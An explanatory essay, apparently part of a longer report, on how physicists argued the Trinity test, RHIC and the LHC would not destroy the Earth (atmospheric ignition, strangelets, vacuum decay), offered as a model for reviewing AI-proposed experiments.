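# Safety reviews of high-energy physics experiments as a template for assessing AI-proposed research

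## The physics safety reviews and the question of AI-designed research

Physicists have several times written safety arguments for experiments that somebody feared would destroy the Earth. A safety argument is a written case, made before an experiment, that a specific disaster will not happen or is less likely than a stated bound. The best-known examples concern the first atomic bomb, which the United States tested in July 1945 under the codename Trinity, and two particle colliders, which drive beams of particles into each other. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened in 2000 at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) started up in 2008 at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva.

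Most safety work begins with a record of accidents. Aviation authorities know roughly how often aircraft crash and why, and can check a new design against old failures. An experiment that creates conditions for the first time has no such record, and if the feared accident is the end of the Earth, reviewers can't wait for one to accumulate. They can instead calculate from theory what ought to happen, or look for a natural precedent, meaning evidence that nature has already produced the same conditions many times without the feared result. Both methods have a weakness. Physicists often build the machine to test the theory in a range where it is untested, and natural conditions never exactly match those in the laboratory.

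Adrian Kent also pointed out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2000) that the proposed disasters usually rest on speculation about phenomena that have no evidence behind them but do not at first sight contradict the known laws of physics. A reviewer who wants to reassure people therefore has to rule out something that nobody can describe very well.

### The reviews from 1942 to 2008

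At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that a fission bomb could heat the air enough to fuse its nitrogen nuclei, starting a reaction that would spread through the whole atmosphere. According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), J. Robert Oppenheimer took a train to Chicago that summer to discuss the problem with Arthur Compton, who ran the project's metallurgical laboratory. Hans Bethe, head of the theory division at Los Alamos, estimated the probability as very low. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the reasoning in a classified report in 1946, the year after the Trinity test, so the report itself could not have served as a safety argument for that test. Its abstract, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, concludes only that no self-sustaining reaction is "likely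 to be started".

The next and larger fear was vacuum decay, a hypothetical change of empty space to a lower-energy state that would spread at close to the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. In 1983 the astrophysicists Hut and Rees asked, in *How stable is our vacuum?*, whether a particle accelerator could set it off. Hut explains in *Vacuum Stability* that they were thinking of future machines, which might create conditions that had never arisen naturally on Earth. Physicists have not settled whether our vacuum is the stable one, and the question is the subject of a 2025 expert survey, *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*.

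RHIC's safety review began with a 1999 letter to Scientific American, in which a reader asked whether the new collider might make miniature black holes that would devour the planet. Frank Wilczek, a physicist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, dismissed the black holes in his printed reply but brought up strangelets, hypothetical small lumps of matter that contain strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks found in ordinary nuclei. The worry is that a strangelet of the wrong kind could convert the ordinary matter it touched into more of itself. Newspapers took up the story, and in July Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, convened a panel of four physicists, including Wilczek. The panel reported at the end of September in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Busza, Jaffe and colleagues, 1999). *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*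 (Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, 1999), published the same month by three physicists based at CERN, set out to bound the strangelet risk from observation alone, without relying on theories of how strangelets form.

CERN commissioned two safety reviews of its own collider, the LHC. Six physicists, only one of whom worked at CERN, wrote *Study of potentially dangerous events during heavy-ion collisions at the LHC* (Blaizot, Iliopoulos and colleagues, 2003). Five years later, CERN's management asked for an update, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008). Four of its five authors belonged to CERN's theory division. The president of the CERN Council, the body of member governments that controls the laboratory, then requested a second opinion, which the CERN Scientific Policy Committee gave in its *SPC Report on LSAG Documents*. Besides black holes, strangelets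 and vacuum decay, the CERN reviews considered magnetic monopoles, hypothetical particles with a single magnetic pole that might make protons decay.

| Review | Feared event | Who asked | Who answered | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wartime calculations and the 1946 Los Alamos report | A bomb ignites the nitrogen in the air | Teller, at Berkeley in 1942 | Bethe during the war; Konopinski, Marvin and Teller in 1946 | Very low probability (Bethe); energy losses always exceed gains (1946) |
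| Hut and Rees, 1983 | An accelerator triggers vacuum decay | The authors themselves | The authors | "Completely negligible" |
| Busza and colleagues, 1999 | Black holes, vacuum decay or strangelets at RHIC | Brookhaven's director | Four physicists from MIT, Yale and the Institute for Advanced Study | "Firmly excluded" by evidence, theory or both |
| Dar and colleagues, 1999 | Strangelets at RHIC | The authors, after the public alarm | Three physicists based at CERN | Safe to run RHIC for 500 million years |
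| Blaizot and colleagues, 2003 | Black holes, strangelets, vacuum decay or monopoles at the LHC | CERN's management | Six physicists, one from CERN | "No basis for any conceivable threat" |
| Ellis and colleagues, 2008 | The same four | CERN's management | Five physicists, four from CERN | Confirmed the 2003 verdict and called it stronger |

According to *Disaster Scenarios at Nuclear Accelerators*, an internal committee at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory considered whether the Bevalac, an accelerator dating from 1974, could create a hypothetical dense form of nuclear matter that would destroy the Earth. The committee judged the possibility remote and let the experiments proceed.

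None of these reviews recommended stopping an experiment, and all the formal commissions came from the institutions that wanted to run the machines. The verdicts may still be right, and the physics in most of the reviews looks very solid. But with this record, an outsider can learn little from a favourable verdict alone and has to judge the arguments behind it.

### Colliders, cosmic rays and cross sections

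RHIC strips gold atoms of their electrons and sends the bare nuclei around a 2.4-mile ring in two beams travelling in opposite directions, as *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) describes. Where the beams cross, some nuclei collide, part of their energy turns into new particles, and detectors record what flies out. The LHC does the same with protons and lead nuclei. Its designers planned for 7 TeV per proton. A TeV is a trillion electronvolts, and an electronvolt (eV) is the energy an electron gains when accelerated through one volt.

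A head-on collision between two fast protons makes much more energy available for producing new particles than a collision between a fast proton and one at rest. This available energy is called the centre-of-mass energy. Two 7 TeV protons that meet head-on have no net momentum, so all 14 TeV is available. If a fast proton strikes one at rest, the debris has to keep moving forward, and most of the energy goes into that motion. For a very fast proton of energy *E*, the available energy is only about √(2*mc*²*E*), where *mc*² is the proton's rest energy, a little under a thousandth of a TeV. To match the LHC, a proton striking one at rest needs an energy of about 10¹⁷ eV, or 100,000 TeV.

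Cosmic rays are natural examples of such projectiles. They are fast nuclei from space that strike the Earth, the Moon, stars and one another, and the most energetic on record reach about 10²⁰ eV. Ellis and colleagues put the flux at or above 10¹⁷ eV at about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ per square centimetre per second. The Earth's surface is about 5 × 10¹⁸ square centimetres, so roughly 250,000 of these cosmic rays arrive every second, or more than 3 × 10²² over 4.5 billion years. Each of the LHC's two main detectors was expected to record about 10¹⁷ proton collisions over its planned life, so cosmic rays have already produced the equivalent of roughly a hundred thousand LHC programmes on the Earth alone.

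Marburger made the same argument for his own machine, and Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Black Holes at RHIC?* quotes him: "RHIC does not take us beyond the limits of natural phenomena." But the comparison is imperfect, because a cosmic ray that hits the Earth throws its products forward at nearly the speed of light, while a collider can leave a new particle almost at rest, where it has more opportunity to do damage. Much of the later work addressed that difference.

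Some of the alarm about RHIC came from confusing total energy with concentrated energy. To trigger anything new, energy has to be concentrated in a very small volume. A gold nucleus contains 197 protons and neutrons, and at RHIC each carries about 0.1 TeV, so two colliding nuclei have a total energy of about 40 TeV, more than any earlier accelerator had reached. Busza and colleagues replied that if total energy were the right measure, a batter hitting a major-league fastball would be doing a far more dangerous experiment. A fastball carries around 100 joules, over ten million times the energy of the gold collision, but that energy is spread among roughly 10²⁶ protons and neutrons, so each has less than a hundred-thousandth of an electronvolt.

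The panel used a better measure, the energy at which the smallest constituents collide, mainly quarks and the gluons that bind them. By that measure, RHIC's energies were not new, because the Tevatron near Chicago and CERN's earlier LEP collider had already studied more energetic collisions of elementary particles. The LHC did reach higher energies, but Ellis and colleagues compared the energy released when two of its protons collide to that of two colliding mosquitoes.

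The last concept is the cross section, which measures, in units of area, how likely two particles are to react when they meet. A larger cross section means a more likely reaction, just as a larger target is hit more often. Each reaction has its own cross section, so a nucleus can have a fairly large one for some collisions and a vanishingly small one for fusion. Bethe's wartime estimate could not settle the matter because nobody had measured the cross section for nitrogen fusing with nitrogen. As Wiescher and Langanke note, the physicists therefore could not call ignition impossible.

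Reviewers can also use cross sections to estimate how many collisions to expect. Dar and colleagues used RHIC's design luminosity, a measure of how intensely the beams cross, of 2 × 10²⁶ per square centimetre per second. For the cross section, they used about 6.5 × 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres, the value for two lead nuclei, which are very similar to gold nuclei. Multiplying the two gives about 1,300 collisions a second, which over six months of running a year yields the paper's figure of 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions annually.

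### Risk per collision and risk per programme

The number of collisions matters because a safety argument usually bounds the risk of a single collision, while everyone bears the risk of all the collisions together. If each of *N* collisions independently has a probability *p* of causing disaster, the probability of at least one disaster is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ, which is very nearly *N* × *p* when that product is small.

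From the rate at which stars explode, Dar and colleagues derived an upper bound of about 10⁻¹⁹ on the probability that one RHIC collision makes a dangerous slow-moving strangelet. Taking that bound as if it were the actual risk:

- one collision carries a risk of 10⁻¹⁹;
- a year's experiment, with 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions, carries 2 × 10⁻⁹, or one in 500 million;
- a ten-year research programme carries 2 × 10⁻⁸, or one in 50 million.

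The "500 million years" in the table comes from the middle line. It is the average wait for one dangerous strangelet if the true risk equals the bound, so one could appear sooner. The true risk may well be zero. Still, the choice of unit can change the number enormously. For the same machine, the ten-year figure is 200 billion times the per-collision figure. A programme can also extend beyond a single machine. A thousand unrelated experiments, each with a risk of one in 500 million, would together carry a risk of about one in 500,000.

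### From a few machines to many proposals

RHIC was one machine with a published design, and four physicists could spend about two months reviewing it. The LHC's reviewers had longer: CERN (2008) dates the project's inception to 1994, nine years before the first of the two safety reports and fourteen before the first beam. An AI-designed experiment, meaning one whose aim, method or materials an AI system mainly chose, whoever carries it out, may come with no such notice. AI systems can propose more experiments than any panel could read, across fields where the feared event may have no name yet and no natural process has already tested for it, as cosmic-ray collisions did for the colliders. At the RHIC panel's pace, one panel would need more than 160 years to review a thousand proposals. Most proposals would not need such a full review, but somebody has to decide which ones do, and on what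 evidence. The question is how much of the physicists' method still works when the experiments are many, varied and quick to arrive, and whether approving the laboratory or the AI system could work where reviewing each experiment cannot.

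## Calculating the worst case for atmospheric ignition

When physicists can't measure a quantity that determines whether a disaster would happen, they can assume its most dangerous plausible value and check whether the disaster would happen then. If it wouldn't, they don't need to know the true value. The Los Alamos work on igniting the air is the earliest full example of this method, and other physicists later measured what the Los Alamos physicists could only assume.

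### From Teller's question to the 1946 report

According to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023), the physicists at the Berkeley meeting of July 1942 included Bethe, Teller and Konopinski. The group discussed whether a fission bomb could set off a much larger explosion by fusion, in which light nuclei join and release energy. Nuclei are positively charged and repel one another, so they fuse only if they collide very fast, which in a gas requires an enormous temperature. Teller hoped that a fission bomb could heat a tank of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, enough to fuse it. Bethe told the journalist John Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, that Teller then asked whether the same heat might fuse the nitrogen in the air.

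The philosopher Toby Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, explains that a runaway fire in the atmosphere seemed possible at first only because Teller had used very conservative assumptions. Ord notes that scientists use "conservative" in two opposite senses. In 1939, when Leo Szilard wanted to keep the uranium chain reaction secret, Enrico Fermi thought it was conservative to play down the chance that the reaction would work, while Szilard thought it was conservative to assume that it would. Teller was being conservative in Szilard's sense. Bethe thought Teller had overdone it. In a 1982 interview quoted in Philip Ball's *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, in Nautilus, Bethe said he had not believed the scare "from the first minute".

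A worst-case calculation can rule out a disaster, in which case the reviewer can stop, but it can't show that the disaster is possible. If the disaster occurs in the calculation, the assumptions may have been too extreme, and someone has to work out which of them can be tightened.

Accounts differ on when Oppenheimer went to see Compton. Ball says July 1943, but the summer of 1942 fits better with Bethe's memory and the date of the Berkeley meeting. By Compton's account, which Wiescher and Langanke summarise, the two men decided that they needed further experiments to confirm that the air was safe. Those experiments were not done until the 1950s.

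After Bethe's first estimate, Teller put Konopinski on the problem at Los Alamos. The version of their argument available to the public today is LA-602, a 1946 report they wrote with Marvin. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an earlier report in 1943, but historians mostly just mention it, so it's hard to say how good the argument was at the time of the Trinity test. In October 1945, Teller wrote to Fermi that the risk had been greater at Trinity than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because at Trinity the physicists had been extrapolating further from known facts. He was promoting the hydrogen bomb at the time and had a motive to draw that contrast.

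### How much energy nitrogen could release

A nuclear reaction can spread through the air only if each newly heated region gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller therefore compared these two rates at every temperature. Where they lacked knowledge, they followed a policy of "exaggerating the dangers at any point which appears at all questionable".

*Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* focuses on reactions between nitrogen nuclei. Nitrogen makes up most of the air, and its nuclei are less tightly bound than those of oxygen, so rearranging them releases more energy. In the most dangerous reaction, two nitrogen nuclei turn into a magnesium nucleus and an alpha particle, which is a fast helium nucleus. This releases 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV) by the values of the time, or about 17.2 MeV by modern ones. Two nitrogen nuclei can also turn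 into oxygen and carbon, the outcome that Bethe remembered Teller describing, but this releases only about 10.5 MeV. They can merge into silicon and release more energy, but this happens rarely, and the energy leaves as gamma rays that do nothing to keep the fire going. The paper assumes that every reaction releases the full 17.7 MeV.

The cross section was harder because they had no measurement of it. They used the geometric cross section, which counts a reaction whenever two nuclei touch. Two nitrogen nuclei touch when their centres are about 8.2 × 10⁻¹³ centimetres apart, and a circle of that radius has an area of about 2 × 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres, or 2 barns. The same distance determines the Coulomb barrier, the energy two nuclei need to overcome their electrical repulsion and touch, which is about 8.6 MeV for nitrogen.

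*Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* then gives two versions of the calculation. In the first, the cross section stays at 2 barns at every energy, as if the repulsion did not exist. In the second, it reaches 2 barns only above the barrier and falls steeply below it, following George Gamow's formula for the small chance that nuclei get through the barrier by quantum tunnelling.

Two barns is a generous figure but not an absolute ceiling. Slow neutrons have reaction cross sections of hundreds of barns with some nuclei, because a slow particle behaves like a wave much wider than its target. Nitrogen nuclei that meet at 10 MeV have wavelengths smaller than the nuclei and behave more like colliding balls, so the size of the target is a sensible limit. At lower energies their wavelengths are longer, but electrical repulsion suppresses the reaction.

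With these assumptions the gain takes one line. For each nitrogen nucleus it is

gain = ½ × *n* × *σ* × *v* × 17.7 MeV,

where *n* is the number of nitrogen nuclei per cubic centimetre (4 × 10¹⁹), *σ* is the cross section, *v* is the average speed at which two nuclei approach each other, and the half avoids counting each reaction twice. Physicists often state very high temperatures as energies, and 1 MeV corresponds to about 11.6 billion degrees. At a temperature of *T* MeV, *v* is about 5.9 × 10⁸ × √*T* centimetres per second. Putting in 2 barns gives a gain of 0.42 × √*T* MeV per microsecond, or about 1.3 MeV per microsecond at a temperature of 10 MeV.

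They also looked for other reactions that could add to this. A bomb might raise clouds of steam from the ocean, and the hydrogen in the steam could react with nitrogen, but hydrogen nuclei are smaller targets and would be much scarcer. The products of the first reactions could also hit more nitrogen. They did have some data on these collisions, from experiments that fired neutrons and alpha particles at nitrogen. Even at the most favourable energies, the cross section reached only about an eighth of a barn.

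### How much energy the hot air would lose

At these temperatures, electrons are free of their atoms. Whenever one swerves past a nucleus, it emits an X-ray. This radiation is called bremsstrahlung, German for "braking radiation". Ordinary air is transparent to most of it at this scale, so the X-rays carry energy out of the hot region.

Only the electrons lose much energy this way, so the calculation depends on how hot they get. It assumes that the fragments from each reaction first give all their energy to other nuclei, which then pass it on to the electrons more slowly. The nuclei can therefore be much hotter than the electrons. This again exaggerates the danger, since hotter nuclei fuse faster and cooler electrons radiate less. The electron temperature is the one at which electrons radiate energy as fast as they receive it from the nuclei. For nuclei at 10 MeV, standard plasma formulas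 give an electron temperature of about half an MeV and a loss of roughly 2 MeV per microsecond for each nitrogen nucleus.

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller called the ratio of losses to gains the "safety factor". Below 1, the reaction would sustain itself. At low temperatures, losses are thousands of times greater than gains once the calculation includes the Coulomb barrier. As the air gets hotter, more nuclei clear the barrier and the ratio falls quickly. Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* reprints the abstract, which gives the lowest value as "about 1.6 just beyond a 10-MeV temperature" and describes this as the only disquieting feature of the result. The rates calculated above, roughly 2 for losses and 1.3 for gains, agree with that value.

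A factor of 1.6 is a small margin. The gain is proportional to the cross section, so gains would have equaled losses if the cross section had been 3.2 barns instead of 2. The argument was convincing only to someone who accepted that 2 barns was already too high, and in 1946 the evidence for that was theoretical.

Hot electrons lose energy when they swerve past nuclei, and also when they hit X-rays and give them extra energy, a form of Compton scattering. In a small fireball this second loss hardly matters, because the X-rays escape before they meet an electron. An X-ray typically travels some tens of metres in air before it scatters. *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* estimated that the effect would become important once the burning had spread roughly a hundred metres, a short distance compared with the depth of the atmosphere. A fire would have to grow past that size to burn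 the whole atmosphere, and it would start losing energy faster as it did.

### How large a bomb it would take

The other half of the argument concerned the bomb. To start a fire that could feed itself, a bomb would have to heat a region large enough to stop the alpha particles that carry most of the energy, because otherwise they would fly out into the cold air. The authors put the radius of that region at 57 metres. The calculation, redone here with modern constants, goes as follows:

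1. A sphere of air with a radius of 57 metres contains about 3.1 × 10³¹ nitrogen nuclei and 2.2 × 10³² electrons.
2. At a temperature of 10 MeV each nucleus has an average energy of 15 MeV, which comes to 4.7 × 10³² MeV. The electrons, at half an MeV, add about 2.6 × 10³² MeV.
3. Complete fission of one kilogram of uranium or plutonium releases about 5 × 10²⁶ MeV.
4. Dividing the total of 7.3 × 10³² MeV by that figure gives about 1.5 million kilograms.

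Trinity released about 20 kilotons of energy by fissioning roughly one kilogram of plutonium. The requirement of 1.5 million kilograms assumes that all the energy heats the air. "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" estimates that at most 1 per cent would, because a fission bomb gives up most of its energy as radiation. That raises the requirement to 150 million kilograms, or nearly 8,000 cubic metres of solid metal, which is consistent with the abstract's statement that the bomb would need a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres.

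The argument from bomb size was weaker for later weapons. LA-602 warned that a bomb burning deuterium might be more dangerous than a fission bomb, because deuterium nuclei have too little charge to make the electrons radiate efficiently. The sphere of heated air could also be smaller. If the nitrogen turned into carbon and oxygen, those heavier fragments would stop sooner, and a sphere of only 7 metres might be enough. It has about 1/540 of the volume of the original sphere, and heating it to 10 MeV would take about 50 megatons, the yield of the bomb that the Soviet Union exploded in 1961. However, that reaction releases less energy, so by the same arithmetic the lowest safety factor would be about 2.7, and real bombs come nowhere near heating air to 10 MeV. LA-602 also did not rely only on the size of available bombs, because its comparison of energy gains and losses held at any temperature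 a bomb could produce.

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller ended less confidently than they began. They allowed for the distant possibility that some less simple kind of burning could sustain itself, and that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might cause worldwide harm through shock and radioactive contamination. They recommended further work because of "the complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations".

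### Objections and the "three in a million"

Percy Bridgman, a physicist known for his work on matter at high pressure, had already raised a similar worry. By March 1946 he had written to Bethe to ask whether the underwater atomic bomb test planned by the United States for that summer at Bikini Atoll might start a fusion reaction in the sea. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics. But he wrote that "even the best human intellect has not imagination enough" to foresee what might happen in such new territory, and that to an outsider the case for taking even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked very weak. He seems to have worried less about the end of the world than about a public backlash against science if people learned that physicists had relied on a flimsy argument.

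The director of Los Alamos forwarded the letter to General Leslie Groves, the head of the bomb project. There is no clear sign that the letter changed the tests, though it may have prompted the three authors to write up their calculation. Bethe published a short article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* the same month, explaining why neither air nor water could explode. The underwater test went ahead on 25 July. LA-602, which dealt with air, not the sea, came three weeks later.

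Bridgman's objection is hard to answer because he was worried about a mechanism that nobody had thought of, and Bethe could rule out only the ones that someone named. Taken strictly, the objection would forbid every experiment under new conditions, so it can't be used to decide which ones to allow. But it still fairly describes what a worst-case calculation leaves out, and LA-602 ends with much the same caveat.

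The public heard a different version in 1959, when *The American Weekly*, a newspaper supplement, published an article by the novelist Pearl Buck about a conversation with Compton. As Inside Science quotes it, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than "approximately three in one million", and calculation then "proved the figures slightly less". That threshold would be one of the first limits set on the acceptable risk of ending the world. AI researchers have since named a proposed risk estimate, the "Compton constant", after him.

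There are good reasons to doubt the number. Ball notes that many of Compton's quotations in the article repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word, and wonders how much of the interview took place. Adrian Kent, in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found it hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced such a figure. LA-602 could not have produced it, because it calculates a ratio of losses to gains. Turning that ratio into a probability would require an estimate of how likely it was that the cross section exceeded 3.2 barns, or that some other assumption failed, and LA-602 does not attempt one. Horgan also gives a different figure, one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

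After the radiation physicist Horace Dudley repeated the figure in the *Bulletin* in 1975, Bethe replied that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". He also thought that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. By then Bethe had three decades of further evidence. The position in 1945 was less certain than his reply suggests, since his colleagues still wanted experiments a year later. But he was right that ignition is not a matter of chance. Energy losses either exceed the gains or they don't, so any probability describes how sure the physicists are that they got the inputs and the mechanism right.

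Compton was in a poor position to judge whether the risk met the threshold he supposedly held. Bethe told Horgan that Compton had seen neither Bethe's calculations nor Konopinski's better ones. Ord credits the scientists with taking the danger seriously, but he points out that secrecy prevented outside review and that the people checking the work wanted the bomb to go ahead. He suggests that the project could have asked a separate team to analyse the problem from scratch, and another to make the strongest case for stopping. Both would have been possible under wartime secrecy. Los Alamos made serious errors in other bomb calculations, including the yield of a 1954 test, so these precautions would have been worthwhile.

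### Testing the assumptions

In the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee built an accelerator to measure the missing cross sections for nitrogen on nitrogen, oxygen on oxygen and other pairs of medium-heavy nuclei. Wiescher and Langanke report that Alexander Zucker, one of the young physicists who made the measurements, was not told directly why anyone wanted them. The question of atmospheric ignition had become more pressing by then because the United States was developing hydrogen bombs up to a thousand times more powerful than Trinity. Physicists were also worrying about oxygen fusion in seawater.

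Zucker and his colleagues found that nitrogen fuses less readily than the geometric cross section implies, so the worst-case assumption overestimated the risk, as intended. If the true cross section was never more than 1 barn, as later measurements suggest, the lowest safety factor was at least 3.2, not 1.6. The margin is larger still in actual explosions, which heat the air to a few million degrees. At those temperatures, tens of thousands of times lower than the 10 MeV at which the safety factor is lowest, the Coulomb barrier prevents almost all fusion.

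Dudley's article led the government to ask for a new review. Batzel (1975) replied in *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe*, describing calculations by the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, the California weapons laboratory he directed. His team chose assumptions well beyond what the measurements allowed. They took a nitrogen cross section five times the geometric value above the barrier, and kept it at 1 barn down to energies more than a thousand times lower. They then modelled a 375-megaton bomb exploding in a small fraction of a microsecond. The reactions died out after adding less than 2.5 per cent to the bomb's energy. In a model ocean with more than a hundred times the real concentration of deuterium, reactions added only 0.006 per cent to the energy of a 500-megaton source.

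Batzel also gave an argument that hardly depends on the cross section. A very large fireball might trap its X-rays instead of losing them, but the trapped radiation would itself absorb energy, in an amount that grows with the fourth power of the temperature. If every nitrogen nucleus in a cubic centimetre of air fused, the 2 × 10¹⁹ pairs would each release 17.7 MeV, or about 57 million joules in all. Shared between the matter and the radiation, that is enough to reach only about 1.4 thousand electronvolts, or some 17 million degrees, and Batzel put the limit at 1.5 thousand. Nitrogen hardly fuses at that temperature. LA-602 contains the same idea without the number. The argument is probably the most persuasive part of the case, because it relies on the energy in the air and the behaviour of radiation, which physicists already knew well in 1946.

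The Livermore team also had to address a proposal by the physicist McNally that alpha particles might multiply through a chain of reactions with nitrogen and a rare form of oxygen. LA-602 had left open this kind of "less simple" burning, but nearly thirty years passed before someone proposed this specific version. Because the mechanism was specific, the team could check it. Batzel answered that the measured cross sections were more than ten times too small to sustain the chain, and that side reactions would absorb the particles it needed.

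Four years later, the Livermore physicists Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood published *Necessary conditions for the initiation and propagation of nuclear-detonation waves* (1979). They worked out what conditions would let a nuclear detonation travel indefinitely through an atmosphere or an ocean, then compared them with conditions on Earth. They concluded that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain such a detonation under any circumstances. An ocean with about twenty times as much deuterium as ours could sustain one, but igniting it would take a bomb of about 20 million megatons, 400,000 times the yield of the largest ever exploded.

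This approach tells a reviewer more than a single worst case does. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had shown that the atmosphere would not ignite under one set of exaggerated assumptions, with a safety margin of at least 1.6. Weaver and Wood identified which physical facts kept the Earth safe and how much they would have to change for ignition to become possible. A reader who doubts an input can then check whether a plausible error in it would matter.

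### What the method needs

The method suited the atmospheric case unusually well, partly because the feared disaster had a specific mechanism. Teller named the reaction, so his colleagues could list what would sustain it and what would stop it. McNally's chain could be checked for the same reason, but Bridgman's fear could not, because he gave no mechanism for it.

The method also needs an upper limit for each unmeasured quantity, calculated from knowledge that the experiment itself is not testing. Physicists could calculate the energy per reaction from the masses of nuclei and an upper limit on the cross section from their size. The electrical forces that hold nuclei apart and make electrons radiate were among the best-understood parts of physics. A laboratory could then check whether the assumed limit was too low by measuring nitrogen fusion directly, without an atomic explosion. Since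 the margin was only 1.6, the wartime project should probably have done this before the test.

Physicists knew much less about strangelets than about atmospheric ignition. They could not set a reliable upper limit on the rate at which a collider might make strangelets, because nobody had ever seen one and theories disagreed about whether they could exist.

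## Listing the conditions a strangelet disaster would need

When reviewers can't put an upper limit on the quantity that matters, they can list the steps a disaster would require and look for evidence against each one. The disaster is at most as likely as its least likely step, and possibly far less likely, so a single impossible step rules it out. Brookhaven's panel took this approach to strangelets in 1999.

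*The Black Hole Case*, by the legal scholar Johnson (2009), identifies Walter Wagner as the reader who wrote to *Scientific American* about black holes. Wilczek replied in print that strangelet production was "a speculative but quite respectable possibility" and that a strangelet disaster was "not plausible", but the reassurance didn't work. Marburger's July panel consisted of Wilczek, Wit Busza and Robert Jaffe of MIT, and Jack Sandweiss of Yale. Its report is dated 28 September.

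### How a strangelet could spread

Protons and neutrons consist of up and down quarks. Two quarks of the same kind can't occupy the same state, so tightly packed quarks have to fill states of higher and higher energy. Strange quarks, a third kind, have their own set of low-energy states. They are heavier and normally decay, but the energy reduction from using these states might be greater than the energy added by their extra mass. Arnold Bodmer in 1971 and Edward Witten in 1984 suggested that matter containing all three kinds, now known as strange matter, might therefore be stable.

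Even if strange matter has less energy than ordinary matter, nuclei would not turn into it by themselves. Changing one or a few quarks into strange ones raises a nucleus's energy, so many would have to change at once. Dar and colleagues put the number at about 56 for iron. A large enough strangelet might avoid this barrier by absorbing nuclei and converting their quarks one at a time.

A strangelet's electric charge determines whether it could absorb nuclei. A negative strangelet that came to rest in a detector's magnet would attract a positive nucleus and absorb some or all of it. The strangelet would then be positive, but it could capture electrons until it was negative again and repeat the cycle. Dar and colleagues calculated that a strangelet of about 0.3 billionths of a gram would be heavy enough to fall to the centre of the Earth. Above about 1.5 billionths of a gram, it would be larger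 than an atom, and its charge would no longer matter. The process might end with a ball about 100 metres in radius and as heavy as the Earth.

A positively charged strangelet would repel nuclei and gather electrons, so it would sit in the surrounding material like an unusual atom. Wagner suggested to the panel that such an atom might still fuse with light elements, so Busza and colleagues calculated the fusion rate for a strangelet with a charge of 6 in hydrogen at room temperature. The rate was effectively zero, at roughly 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ per second.

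### The evidence against each condition

The panel concluded that a disaster would need four conditions. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk without the pressure found inside a neutron star. Very small strangelets would have to last long enough to come to rest in matter. Their stable form would have to be negatively charged. Finally, the collisions would have to be able to make such strangelets.

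The panel judged it "unlikely, but not impossible" that strange matter is stable in bulk. The force that gluons carry between quarks is on average repulsive in this kind of matter. In calculations, strange matter is stable only if the bag constant, which represents the energy needed to confine quarks, is lower than the value physicists usually favour. Astronomers had looked for stars made of strange matter and found none, and searches of ordinary material had found no strangelets. A strangelet with the mass of 100 nucleons (protons or neutrons) might have a charge of only 7, in which case it would behave chemically like nitrogen but weigh about seven times as much.

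Small strangelets would also be less stable, because quarks near a surface are less tightly bound and a small lump is mostly surface. Light nuclei are less stable than iron for the same reason. The panel could not calculate exactly the size at which stability would begin, but considered it unlikely below about 10 to 30 nucleons. To be dangerous, a strangelet would need to last at least a ten-millionth of a second, long enough to leave the detector and stop in its shielding. Strangelets that can shed nucleons mostly decay faster than that.

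A strangelet's charge can be worked out by counting its quarks. An up quark has a charge of +2/3, and down and strange quarks have −1/3 each, so equal numbers of all three give zero. Strange quarks are heavier, so strange matter should contain slightly fewer of them and have a positive charge. A strangelet of 20 nucleons contains 60 quarks. With 12 strange quarks and equal numbers of the other two, its charge is +4, and it needs 22 strange quarks to reach −1. Strong gluon forces can raise the share of strange quarks enough to make the charge negative, but they also push the strangelet apart.

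The panel had the most evidence on production. Nuclear collisions reach temperatures more than ten times too high for something as loosely bound as a strangelet, and the panel compared making one to producing an ice cube in a furnace. Experiments at the Alternating Gradient Synchrotron (AGS), an older Brookhaven accelerator, had measured how often nucleons from the debris stick together. Each extra nucleon reduced the rate to about 2 per cent of what it was. Theorists estimated that each strange quark reduced it further, to about 20 per cent. Starting from a deuteron, which has two nucleons and appears in about every collision, the chance of making a strangelet with 20 nucleons and 22 strange quarks is

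0.02¹⁸ × 0.2²² ≈ 10⁻⁴⁶ per collision.

That gives a total of about 2 × 10⁻³⁵ over RHIC's planned 2 × 10¹¹ gold collisions. The panel considered even this an overestimate, because it assumes that a cluster of ordinary particles always rearranges into a strangelet.

The exponent is very uncertain. For a positively charged strangelet with 20 nucleons and 16 strange quarks, the sticking model predicts one per 10⁴³ collisions, while a model that treats the debris as a hot gas predicts one per 2 × 10²⁷, a rate about 10¹⁶ times higher. Even at the higher rate, RHIC would have only a one in 10¹⁶ chance of making this harmless strangelet, and a negatively charged one would be even less likely.

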